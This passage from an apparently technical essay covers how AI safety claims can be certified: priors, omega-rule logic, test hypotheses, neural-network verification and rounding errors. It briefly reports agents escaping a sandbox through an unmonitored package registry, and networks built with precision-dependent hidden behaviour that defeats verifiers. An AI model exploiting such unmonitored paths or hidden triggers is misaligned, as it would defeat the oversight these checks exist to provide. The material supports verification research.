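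The rest of the prior matters as much as q. Under the uniform part, a faulty assistant fails half the time on average, so 1,000 clean tests are strong evidence against a fault. If the evaluator instead assigns probability 0.5 to "never fails" and 0.5 to a failure rate of one in a million, a faulty assistant would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.999. Passing them would then raise the probability of "never fails" only from 0.5 to 0.50025.

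The tests are even weaker evidence if the alternative is a single leaking prompt, equally likely to be any of the 10^200 prompts of 100 characters. Then 10,000 clean tests change the 0.5 only in the 197th decimal place. This prior is a finite version of de Finetti's lottery. It breaks no rule of probability, but it makes the tests practically useless as evidence that no such prompt exists.

### What could justify the prior

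*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a prior as the assessor's evidence-based beliefs before operational testing. By that standard, an assessor needs evidence to assign a prior probability of 0.5 to "never fails", and can't justify it just by saying that the system is either safe or it isn't.

Salako and Muhammad write that assessors of safety-critical software consider long successful operation in other environments, detailed analysis of blocks of code, and the quality of the development process and the team. For a learned system, a good record elsewhere amounts to more testing. Like a careful development process, it makes a low failure rate more believable, but it hardly helps distinguish a rate of zero from one in a billion. Analysis can give assessors a reason to assign some probability to a rate of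 exactly zero, for example by showing that the assistant has no access to the stored passwords.

Assessors can rarely defend a complete prior. Salako and Muhammad let them state only the parts they can defend, such as the probability that the failure rate lies in a certain range. The method then considers every prior that fits those statements and reports the lowest resulting probability that the next m cases will be safe.

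Suppose an assessor can defend only the statement that there is a 50% chance that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. For this assessor, the method's answer after 1,000 clean tests is that the next 1,000 cases are all safe with probability at least 0.75. The worst prior puts half the belief at exactly one in 10,000 and the other half at about one in 1,000. A system with the second rate has a fair chance of passing 1,000 tests and then failing in the next 1,000. (The calculation keeps the assumption of independent cases, and Salako and Muhammad warn that small departures from it can have a significant effect.)

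The same assessor's degree of belief in the universal claim is 0. A failure rate of "at most one in 10,000" could be exactly one in 10,000 or zero, and at one in 10,000 the assistant eventually fails. Lowering the bound to one in a billion lengthens the time the assistant is likely to run without failing, but the degree of belief that it never fails is still 0. Supporting the universal claim requires evidence that the rate is exactly zero, though evidence that the rate falls within a range can support a long period of safe operation.

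### Probabilities for sentences of arithmetic

Logic might supply the prior without any evidence about the system. Hutter and colleagues show how to give many universal claims a positive prior probability at once. They list all the sentences that hold in at least one model of a suitable kind (roughly, one in which any failure shows up in a case that the language can name). For the ith sentence on the list, they pick a model of this kind in which the sentence holds and give it weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. The resulting probabilities satisfy the Gaifman condition, so clean cases can drive belief in any universal claim on the list towards 1.

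An evaluator can't use this construction to decide how large q should be, because the order of the list is arbitrary. The safety claim gets a prior probability of at least 1/2 if it is first on the list, but the guaranteed minimum is only about one in a million if it is 1,000th. The last table shows how much such a difference matters. No one could program the construction in general either, because no procedure can decide which sentences belong on the list.

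A deeper difficulty arises when each case can be settled by calculation. An evaluator with the assistant's complete program could in principle work out S(n) for any n. Suppose a reasoner gives probability 1 to everything PA proves. If the assistant is in fact safe, PA proves every S(n) by calculation, so the reasoner is already certain of each one. Under the Gaifman condition, the reasoner must then also be certain of the universal claim before anyone runs a test.

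Mercier and colleagues prove that, under the Gaifman condition, such a reasoner gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. The proof is like the proof that PA with the ω-rule decides every sentence of arithmetic, but uses the Gaifman condition in place of the rule. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences, so no formula can define these probabilities and no computer program can compute them.

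They then drop the Gaifman condition and ask only that the probabilities be finitely additive and give 1 to whatever PA proves. Some assignments of this kind are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can print a series of guesses for any sentence and eventually settle on the right value. But the user never learns whether it has settled, or how far off the current guess is. Mercier and colleagues call this "wholly unsatisfying" and show that nothing better is possible. If a program could compute the probabilities themselves, it could build a collection by going through all sentences and adding either the sentence or its negation, always choosing one that left the whole collection with positive probability. The result would be a consistent theory that contains PA, settles every sentence and has axioms a machine can list, which the incompleteness theorem rules out.

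A real evaluator can't meet these standards and has to be unsure about calculations nobody has carried out. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, although the answer is fixed and a reasoner who knew every theorem would know it.

Yuan describes a computable approach called logical induction, in which the probabilities change as a program proves more theorems. No efficiently computable strategy for betting against these probabilities can win unlimited amounts without risking unlimited losses. An evaluator who has the assistant's weights but can't run every prompt is in a similar position to the program. However, the probabilities acquire the good properties Yuan describes only eventually, which is little help to someone who has to sign a certificate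 on a given day.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

An agent that must trust its successors, or its own later judgement, also needs beliefs about its beliefs. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result about such beliefs by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They wanted a system whose language can express its own probabilities and whose beliefs about them are correct.

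A system cannot always know its own probabilities exactly. Let G be the sentence "the system's probability for G is below 1". If that probability is below 1 and the system knows this exactly, it is certain of G, so the probability is 1. If the probability is 1 and the system knows this, it is certain that G is false, so the probability should be 0.

Christiano et al. avoid the contradiction by allowing an arbitrarily small error. If the system's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it lies between them. It can therefore estimate its own probabilities to any number of decimal places without being certain of an exact value. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The system assigns the sentence a probability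 of 30%. It also assigns about a 30% chance that this probability is slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is slightly above. Christiano et al. use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such a system exists, but the theorem doesn't show how to compute one.

According to *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a contradiction follows if the system assigns probability 1 to the general statement that its beliefs about its own probabilities obey this principle. A later proof showed that any such system must assign probability 0 to the combined claim that its probabilities are coherent, meaning that they come from some weighting of models, and that they obey the principle. Researchers had hoped that the system could start with a little confidence in this claim and build on it, but a prior of 0 rules this out.

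The button problem also arises in *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, which uses a related device, an imaginary oracle that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent must press the button if the probability that some later agent will press it is below 1. Let B(i) be the claim that agent i or a later one presses. If B(i) had a probability below 1, so would B(i + 1), and agent i would then have to press, which would make B(i) certain. So every B(i) has probability 1. But the argument doesn't determine which agent presses, and the oracle can consistently give each agent probability 0 of pressing. The post reports that Christiano's system fails in a similar way.

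For every finite group of agents, the oracle assigns probability 0 to the claim that one of them presses, but it assigns probability 1 to the claim that some agent presses. De Finetti's lottery has the same probabilities. An obvious remedy is to require the Gaifman condition, under which the probability that some number has a property is the limit of the probabilities for longer and longer finite lists of numbers. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) examines a theory that includes this condition and in which everything provable has probability 1, including statements about probability itself.

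The theory is consistent, and its purely mathematical theorems are true, but it is ω-inconsistent. The proof adapts McGee's argument about truth. So the Gaifman condition, which works well for beliefs about ordinary cases, can produce an ω-inconsistent theory once the beliefs are also about themselves. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this "almost as bad as full inconsistency" and prefer a version with only finite additivity, which they prove ω-consistent. That version doesn't include the Gaifman condition, so it doesn't by itself rule out beliefs like the oracle's. Their axioms also differ from the rules of Christiano's system, so their results don't show that every self-describing system faces the same choice.

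## Certifying by enumeration or by assumptions about structure

After ten thousand tests without a failure, two evaluators with different priors can still disagree, one almost certain that the assistant never fails and the other almost certain that it will. To show from tests that it never fails, without relying on a prior, an evaluator must either test every input or use some fact about how the system works that ties its behaviour on untested inputs to its behaviour on tested ones.

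### Checking every input

A real computer has limited memory, so it can distinguish only finitely many inputs. Kang and Kim point out that a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, and that checking all of them would be a proof, because the checker knows that the list is complete. If the only inputs are 0 to N − 1, the claim about every input follows from S(0), S(1), …, S(N − 1) by ordinary logic, without the ω-rule.

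Whether anyone can carry out the check depends on N.

| Input | Number of possible inputs |
| --- | --- |
| One 16-bit sensor reading | 65,536 |
| Two 27-bit numbers, as in Dijkstra's multiplier | About 1.8 × 10^16 |
| A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, 8 bits per pixel | About 10^1888 |
| A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^5000 |

The image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256^784 possible images. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads. A computer checking a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10^35 by now, so checking every input in the last two rows is infeasible.

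Enumeration works for some small controllers. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, applied it to networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes close. Each network takes a distance, two angles and two speeds as input. These vary continuously, so Jia and Rinard put a step in front of the network that rounds each value to the nearest of 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and 4 for each speed. This leaves 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible inputs.

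The larger of their two networks processed all of these in 0.87 seconds. For one safety property, which concerns only 60 of the rounded inputs, enumeration took 0.002 seconds, while an existing verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations took 171 seconds. Enumeration is also exact, because the evaluator can run it on the actual flight software and so account for any errors in its arithmetic.

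The certification applies only to the network with the rounding step. An aircraft between two grid points gets the advice for the nearer one, which Jia and Rinard consider acceptable because of earlier simulations. The check shows whether the network gives the advice the specification requires, but not whether that advice prevents collisions.

Developers of other systems can narrow the input in the same way. If customers use an assistant by filling in a form with six menus of ten options each, and the software fixes the random seed, there are a million possible inputs and a developer can test them all. Adding a single free-text box would create too many possible inputs to test.

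Sometimes one can list the paths out of a system instead of its inputs. Kang and Kim note that if a sandbox has finitely many paths to the outside, someone can check that each passes through the monitor, whatever the program inside does. The risk then is that the list does not match the deployed system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and the monitor did not cover that path.

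A finite problem can be hard even for methods cleverer than brute force. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) shows that verifying networks that calculate with rounded numbers is PSPACE-hard when the specifications are written in terms of individual bits. No known method solves every case of a PSPACE-hard problem quickly.

### Contradictions too long to write down

Version C's view combines a verdict of "no leak" for each prompt with the claim that some prompt leaks. On a finite list of prompts, this is an ordinary contradiction. If no assumption links the assistant's behavior on one prompt to its behavior on another, deriving the contradiction requires every verdict, because without the verdict on prompt k, the remaining statements are all true of an assistant that leaks only on prompt k. With 10^5000 prompts, the derivation therefore has at least 10^5000 lines.

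The logician Rohit Parikh studied contradictions that are out of reach in this sense. Parikh (1971), in *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic*, starts from the number 67^(257^729) and asks what it means to say that its decimal numeral exists, when nobody could ever obtain it. Buss, in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, describes the theory that Parikh built around this question. It adds the word "feasible" to a version of PA, with these axioms among others:

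1. 0 is feasible.
2. If x is feasible, so is x + 1.
3. θ is not feasible, where θ is some particular enormous number.

The induction axioms may not use the word "feasible", since otherwise the first two axioms would immediately prove that every number is feasible.

The theory is inconsistent, because starting at 0 and applying the second axiom θ times proves that θ is feasible. There are also shorter proofs. Call y a permitted jump if adding y to any feasible number gives another feasible number. The second axiom makes 1 a permitted jump. If y is a permitted jump, so is 2y, because we can jump twice. After k doublings, 2^k is feasible, and about 16,610 doublings take us past 10^5000. So θ has to be much bigger than the number of prompts before the contradiction becomes impractical to derive. According to Buss, θ is superexponentially larger than the proof, meaning something like a tower of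 powers, 2^(2^(2^…)).

Parikh proved that for such a θ, the contradiction is harmless in practice. If a proof is short enough relative to θ and its conclusion doesn't mention feasibility, the version of PA without the new axioms proves the same conclusion. *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (Carbone, 1999) summarizes this result as showing that sufficiently short proofs in the theory can prove only true statements of arithmetic.

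This is the finite counterpart of ω-inconsistency. The theory includes every step from 0 to θ and also the negation of what those steps together imply, but no proof that a person or computer could write down will expose the contradiction. Pointing out that real machines are finite therefore changes what the fault is called but doesn't help an evaluator who checks cases one at a time.

The doubling argument also suggests that a general law about the system helps an evaluator far more than a modest reduction in the number of inputs. Listing a verdict for each of 10^5000 prompts takes 10^5000 lines, whereas a single law that links each prompt to the next covers them all in about 16,610 short steps.

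Buss also describes a later theorem of Parikh's in which instances do yield the universal claim. In a suitable version of PA, if there is a fixed number k such that every S(n) has a proof of at most k lines, then the theory proves "for all x, S(x)". PA doesn't prove that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, so no fixed number of lines is enough to prove this for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on. To use the theorem, a tester would still have to establish a claim about every n, namely that S(n) has a proof of at most k lines.

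### Systems that a few tests pin down

Suppose a routine should return x² + x for every number x, and its builder can guarantee that it computes some polynomial of degree at most 2. An evaluator tests it on 0, 1 and 2 and gets the correct answers 0, 2 and 6. The difference between the routine and its specification is then a polynomial of degree at most 2 that equals zero at three points, so it must be zero everywhere. Three tests have therefore settled infinitely many cases. In general, d + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree at most d.

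The three tests are enough only because the degree is guaranteed to be at most 2. If the degree could be 3, the routine might compute x² + x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), which passes the same tests but returns 18 instead of 12 when x is 3. With no limit on the degree, a routine with an extra term of this kind could pass any finite set of tests and still be wrong on other inputs, just as the assistant could pass every test and still fail on a single untested prompt.

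Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gives a complete test suite for a more useful class of systems. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and next input together determine its output and its next state. Chow compares a design that may contain errors with the correct machine, which the evaluator knows only through a specification. If the design has n states and the correct machine has at most m, where m is at least n, the tests combine three parts:

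1. For every transition in the design, an input sequence that leads up to it and one that also takes it.
2. Every possible string of up to m − n further inputs, including the empty string.
3. A set of sequences that can tell any two states of the design apart by their outputs.

Chow proves that if the two machines give the same outputs for all these combinations, they give the same outputs for input sequences of any length. The proof assumes that both machines accept the same inputs, that neither has redundant states and that every state is reachable.

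The limit m rules out long hidden triggers. A machine that misbehaves only after a secret code needs states to track how much of the code it has received. If it has few states to spare, the code must be short, and the second part of the suite includes all short strings. Each additional state that the evaluator allows for multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of possible inputs. With 100,000 tokens as inputs, allowing for five extra states requires about 10^25 times as many tests.

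Chow worked through three real designs with pencil and paper. A graphics command language with 7 states and 18 inputs needed about 400 sequences, which uncovered eight errors. Part of a process-control system needed 48, and these exposed an error that tests covering every transition could have missed. A simplified telephone-switching design needed 135, most of which were never verified. In all three cases Chow assumed that the correct machine had as many states as the design, and the paper acknowledges that the limit has to come from human judgement. (Research on such suites continues. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024), for instance, gives a quick way to check whether one can drop tests without losing completeness.)

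The same evidence can settle a claim under one assumption and leave it open under another. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) describes an experiment in which a moving object froze whenever it was about to enter a disc-shaped patch, and the task was to work out the rule from recorded contacts. Three contacts on the edge, not in a straight line, identify the patch exactly if it is known to be a circle, and all 20 samples contained three such contacts. But in every sample, the recorded contacts also fitted a different region, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Only knowledge of the patch's shape can rule that region out.

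### Stating the assumption with the tests

Marie-Claude Gaudel's theory of testing makes assumptions like these explicit. *Testing can be formal, too* begins with the exhaustive test set, which contains every instance of every requirement in the specification. That set is usually infinite, so testers choose a finite part of it, and each way of choosing amounts to a further hypothesis about the program. Two kinds of hypothesis are common.

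A uniformity hypothesis is the assumption that if the program passes on any one input in a group, it passes on all of them. For the password assistant, the group might be "all direct requests for a password in English", and the tester would then need to try only one such request.

A regularity hypothesis is the assumption that a program that passes on every input up to size k will pass on every input. For example, a tester might assume that an assistant that is safe in all conversations of up to three turns is also safe in longer ones. Chow's limit on the number of states gives a reason to believe such a hypothesis, because under that limit all the necessary tests are short.

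Both are bridging premises. Gaudel holds that nobody should present a test set without its hypotheses, and so treats the two as a pair. A pair is valid if, whenever the hypotheses hold, only correct programs pass the tests. Weaker hypotheses generally need more tests. One extreme combines minimal assumptions with the exhaustive test set, and the other assumes that the program is correct and uses no tests. The second pair is also valid, so a useful test report needs support for its hypotheses as well as a valid pair.

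Gaudel (2017) says in lecture slides that there is no sensible way to test a system that could be "any demonic system". It is reasonable to assume some things, such as that the machine handles whole numbers correctly. Other assumptions can be checked separately by inspecting the program or running preliminary tests. *Formal Methods for Software Testing* adds that explicit hypotheses guide these checks. For example, if a certificate assumes that the assistant treats requests in all languages alike, a reviewer knows to try the same requests in different languages.

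No general method can supply the right hypotheses for every program. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart looked for rules for choosing tests such that passing the tests would imply that the program is correct. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, describes the two properties they required of a rule, reliability and validity. A rule is reliable if a program that passes one test set chosen by the rule passes all of them. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some test set chosen by the rule reveals it. If a rule has both properties, any error would make the program fail some test set and therefore all of them, so passing one set would show that the program is correct. In 1976 W. E. Howden showed that no computable rule has both properties for all programs.

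A sufficient finite test set always exists. For a faulty program, one input on which it fails is enough, and a correct program needs no tests. But no procedure can find such a set for every program, even when every test finishes, because it would let us sort all programs into correct and faulty ones and so solve the halting problem.

Programmers usually settle for coverage, which means testing until every line of the program, every branch or every path through it has run at least once. A one-line routine that squares its input when it should double it passes the test x = 2, even though that test covers its only line and only path. *Program Testing Complexity and Test Criteria* (1980) reports that even for very restricted classes of programs, none of these kinds of coverage comes close to guaranteeing that there are no errors.

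### Which assumptions hold for neural networks

The most natural bridging premise for a neural network is that similar inputs get similar treatment. Adversarial inputs are direct evidence against it. These are ordinary inputs with small, deliberate changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make the network give a wrong answer. A single pair of original and altered inputs refutes the uniformity hypothesis for any group that contains both. Rewording harmful requests had a comparable effect on the chat models in Mittal's audit. A model need not treat requests alike just because a human reader would group them as having the same meaning.

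Altering an input can change which faults a test exposes, even when the correct answer stays the same. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, planted faults in an image classifier to make 101 faulty versions. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of these, and adversarially altered copies exposed 46. The difference is small, but if the copies were interchangeable with the originals, they would have exposed the same versions.

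Line coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested, because a single input typically runs all the code. In 2017, researchers therefore began measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates beyond some threshold. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen variants. Kim and colleagues examined a prominent one, NLC, which measures how widely the units' outputs vary across the tests. Adding tests can lower this variance. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in some unit, the variance is 100, and adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

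NLC deals with this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling one test set changed it by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Older measures based on thresholds avoid these defects, but Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which higher neuron coverage sometimes went with worse fault detection. Coverage can still help testers look for gaps. A bridging premise would have to be that a network with full neuron coverage behaves safely on its untested inputs, and nobody has shown this.

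A Lipschitz bound gives a much stronger premise. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than Lr. Suppose a danger score has Lipschitz constant L and must not rise above 0. The evaluator chooses a grid so that every possible input lies within a distance τ of some grid point, then checks that the score is at most −Lτ at every grid point. The score at any input can exceed the score at the nearest grid point by at most Lτ, so it is at most 0 everywhere.

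Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, uses this argument to certify that neighbouring paths of a physical system, such as a pendulum, converge. The value of L must be certain, so Preciado calculates it from the system's equations and rounds every step in the cautious direction. The method never certifies a false claim, but it can reject a true one that holds by too small a margin. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses similar margins, because meeting a safety condition at representative points doesn't ensure it holds between them.

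The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The table applies Preciado's formula to inputs that range from −1 to 1, with L = 10 and a score that never rises above −0.1.

| Number of inputs | Grid points along each input | Grid points in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 143 | About 20,000 |
| 3 | 175 | About 5.4 million |
| 784 | 2,801 | About 10^2703 |

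For a 28-by-28 image, this grid has more points than there are 8-bit images, so checking every image would be less work.

For language models, the value of L is a further obstacle. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports attempts to limit L in transformers, the type of network behind chat assistants. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary baseline, the researchers had to let the bound rise to 10^264. The true constant may be far smaller, but a certificate can use only the bound. A chat assistant also uses the network's scores to choose each word, so a tiny change in the scores can switch the reply from a refusal to one that reveals a password.

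Aguilar Martín shows that if two models each have constant L and differ by η at some point, they must differ by more than ε everywhere within a distance of (η − ε)/2L, because their difference can shrink by at most 2L per unit of distance. With a modest L, a large error therefore can't be confined to an arbitrarily small region. An "if" statement can make a program's output jump, so this limit doesn't apply to it. In one experiment, a model of a cart's world left out a wall but was exact everywhere else. The model could pass a test on random runs that never touched the wall, but a planner that used it drove the cart into the wall and got it stuck there in every episode.

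Aguilar Martín worked out that, for models with L up to 5.77, passing the test in that experiment rules out an error as large as the missing wall, but only in the region that the random runs covered well, where just 1.9% of the planner's queries fell. A chat assistant's software also contains hard rules, such as filters and permission checks, so a smoothness premise about the network wouldn't cover the whole system.

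Many networks are also exactly piecewise linear. Their units are ReLUs, which output 0 for negative totals and pass positive totals on unchanged. While the same units stay active, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs. With n inputs, n + 1 suitably placed tests determine that function, as two points determine a line. But each combination of active units can have its own linear function. Jia and Rinard's smaller aircraft network has 250 such units, which allows up to 2^250, or about 10^75, combinations. Most of them may never occur, but test results don't show which ones do or where one linear piece ends and the next begins. To find that out, an evaluator has to work from the weights.

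## Certifying by proof

An evaluator who has a system's code or weights can reason about an arbitrary input, and so cover all inputs with one argument. For example, suppose a routine accepts any number x and returns the smaller of x and 100. It returns x if x is at most 100, and 100 otherwise, so it never returns more than 100. This argument assumes only that x is a number, so it applies to every number.

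### Invariants

For a program that runs for many steps, the proof usually works by induction on the number of steps. Kang and Kim describe the standard method, which is to find an invariant, a property of the program's state that holds at the start, still holds after each step and rules out a violation. Each condition concerns one state or one step, so an evaluator can check it from the code without following a run. Together the conditions show that no run, however long, contains a violation.

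Suppose an AI agent spends money through a payment service with a limit of $500. The agent reserves an amount, and the service later pays that reservation in full. Let s be the total paid so far and r the total of unpaid reservations. The service accepts a new reservation of a dollars only if s + r + a is at most 500. The claim is that s never exceeds 500.

The proof needs a stronger invariant than the claim itself. In a state where s is 400 and there is an unpaid reservation of 300, the claim holds, but the next payment breaks it. This state never arises, but the proof has to show that. It can do so with the invariant that s + r is at most 500. This holds at the start, when both are 0. A new reservation preserves it because the service checks the sum first, and a payment preserves it because payments only move money from r to s.

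The last step is to show that this property excludes a violation, and attempting it exposes a bug. Keeping s + r at or below 500 guarantees that s is at most 500 only if r can't be negative, but the service lets the agent reserve −100 dollars. The agent could then reserve 600, which brings r to 500, and have the service pay the 600. A tester might never try a negative amount, but nobody can complete the proof without ruling it out. Once the service rejects negative amounts, the proof works.

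This proof assumes nothing about how the agent behaves. The agent could be a language model of any size, and could retrain itself, as long as all its payments go through the service and it can't alter the service. Kang and Kim cite an operating-system kernel and a compiler, both from 2009, as software with proofs of this general kind. They recommend designing any system that contains an agent so that it can be proved safe before deployment. A search for a proof afterwards may fail, and there is no rule for when to give up.

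### A program that writes the proofs

The ω-rule requires infinitely many proofs, one for each number. Its computable version requires a single program that prints a proof of S(n) when given any n. The program is finite, so a person can write it down, unlike the infinite list of proofs.

This restriction doesn't weaken the rule. Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that the computable version still yields every true sentence of arithmetic. *Completeness of the Primitive Recursive ω-Rule* (Frittaion, 2021) sketches a proof that uses Kurt Schütte's earlier idea of working backwards from the sentence. To prove "A and B", the program tries to prove both. To prove "for all x, A(x)", it starts a separate branch for each number. To prove "for some x, A(x)", it tries 0, 1, 2 and so on. A branch ends when it reaches a true statement about named numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5. Every branch ends if the original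 sentence is true; otherwise, at least one goes on forever.

The same recipe produces a tree for a false sentence, and every step in that tree is correct. Someone who has the program must therefore know that every branch ends before they can tell that the tree is a proof.

The password assistant's developer can write a test script that takes any n, runs the assistant on input n and prints the transcript. A clean transcript proves S(n), so if the assistant is safe, the script counts as a proof of the universal claim under the computable ω-rule. But to know that the script is a proof, the developer would have to know that it prints a clean transcript for every n, which is the universal claim itself.

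Frittaion's work also implies that no formula of arithmetic picks out the valid proofs of this kind, however many times it alternates "every" and "some", so no computer program can do so either. This remains true if the rule is restricted to programs that always finish because the length of each loop is fixed in advance.

To certify a claim with the rule, someone therefore has to prove that the program works for every n. In the earlier example of 0 + x = x, a program can print the proof for 0 and then add one stage for each further number. It works for every n because adding a stage to the proof for n gives the proof for n + 1, which is the same step from x to x + 1 that ordinary induction uses.

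The evaluator must also trust the theory in which the program writes its proofs. In 1962, Solomon Feferman showed that every true sentence of arithmetic eventually becomes provable if one starts with PA, adds the assumption that what it proves is true, does the same for the enlarged theory, and continues through infinitely many stages and beyond. But Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's Completeness Theorem*, explain that his method relies on contrived definitions of the theories. To know that such a definition describes the intended theory, we must already know that the sentence we want to prove is true.

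### A small network by hand

The following network is small enough to verify on paper. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

The output is y = h1 + h2. How large can it get?

The quickest method is to calculate a range for each quantity in turn. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, h1 lies between 0 and 1. So does h2, which means y is at most 2. This proves the bound for every input, but the bound is loose because h1 is largest when x2 is 0 and h2 is largest when x2 is 1, so they can't both reach 1 on the same input.

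A better method writes each unit's bound in terms of the inputs. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. Applying this to both units gives y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x1 + x2)/2 = x1 + 1/2. The x2 terms cancel, and since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 1.5.

Splitting on which units are active gives the exact answer:

| h1 active? | h2 active? | Output y | Upper bound |
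| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| No | Yes | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 2x1 − 1 | 1 |

These cases cover every input, so y is at most 1, which it reaches when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. With a safety limit of 1.2, the network would be safe, but neither of the first two methods could certify it, so a failed proof attempt is not evidence of a fault.

Larger networks have too many combinations of active units to check every one, so practical verifiers calculate bounds first and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose to give an answer.

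### What verifiers can handle

In 2017, Katz and colleagues applied such methods to the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300 units each. They checked ten properties, each covering a whole range of flight situations. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. The 2026 competition used the same networks and properties for 186 problems and allowed 116 seconds for each.

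Other problems in the competition involved much larger networks, including an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The problems for that classifier ranged from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 input values. A network's architecture can also make it difficult to verify. Because transformers are hard to verify, the competition's image-classifying transformers had only two or three layers, and they classified only about 60% of small test images correctly.

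Most of the image problems are to determine whether any small change to a particular picture can alter the network's answer. Ladner and colleagues give results for six classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. One classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, and for 66.0% of the images a verifier could also prove that the answer stayed correct when every colour value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. Another network classified 57.2% correctly, and a verifier could prove that the answer stayed correct under changes of up to 8 levels for 35.5%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 problems remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

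Each of these proofs covers every image close to one test picture, which no amount of testing could do. But 10,000 such proofs cover only 10,000 small regions, and a claim about images outside those regions still needs a bridging premise.

One benchmark of nine control tasks covers every state within fixed limits. The state in each task consists of two to six numbers. A network marks a set of states as safe, and the verifier must show that every state in this set meets the safety constraint and that the system never leaves the set. This is the invariant method again, with a learned network supplying the invariant.

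For language, the competition has a benchmark called safeNLP, which uses two small classifiers with 128 hidden units each. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other is for medical queries. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

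The designers suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of a larger model. A proof about the box would cover more than the rewordings they tried, but another rewording could still fall outside the box. The proof also wouldn't cover the larger model that turns sentences into numbers. Such a proof would therefore fall far short of showing that a chat assistant never reveals a password.

### Rounding errors

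The proofs about the small network assume exact arithmetic. Deployed networks usually use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the precision and the order of the additions. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, where 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24 (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, *No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025).

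Rounding can make the small network's certificate worthless. Suppose someone adds the term 5 × (1 − (2^24 + 1 − 2^24)) to the output. In exact arithmetic the term is 0, so the proof that y is at most 1 still holds. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so the term is 5 and the deployed network never outputs less than 5.

Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or order of the calculations. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to these networks. A more precise verifier wouldn't help, because it would still be verifying the exact network instead of the deployed one. On parallel hardware, the order of additions can vary from run to run. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which allows firm limits on rounding error, as a possible alternative.

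Another approach is to verify the network's program code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems. Without added models of the mathematical library functions, ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 false alarms. PeSCo passed faulty code in 10 cases, which is a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm.

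Rounding also complicates the checking of counterexamples. In competitions before 2026, a counterexample could count even if it met the problem's conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could be marked correct. Now the input must meet the conditions exactly, and a fixed version of a standard program calculates the output. If the output violates the property only when the judges allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't overturn another tool's proof.

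### Where risk remains after a proof

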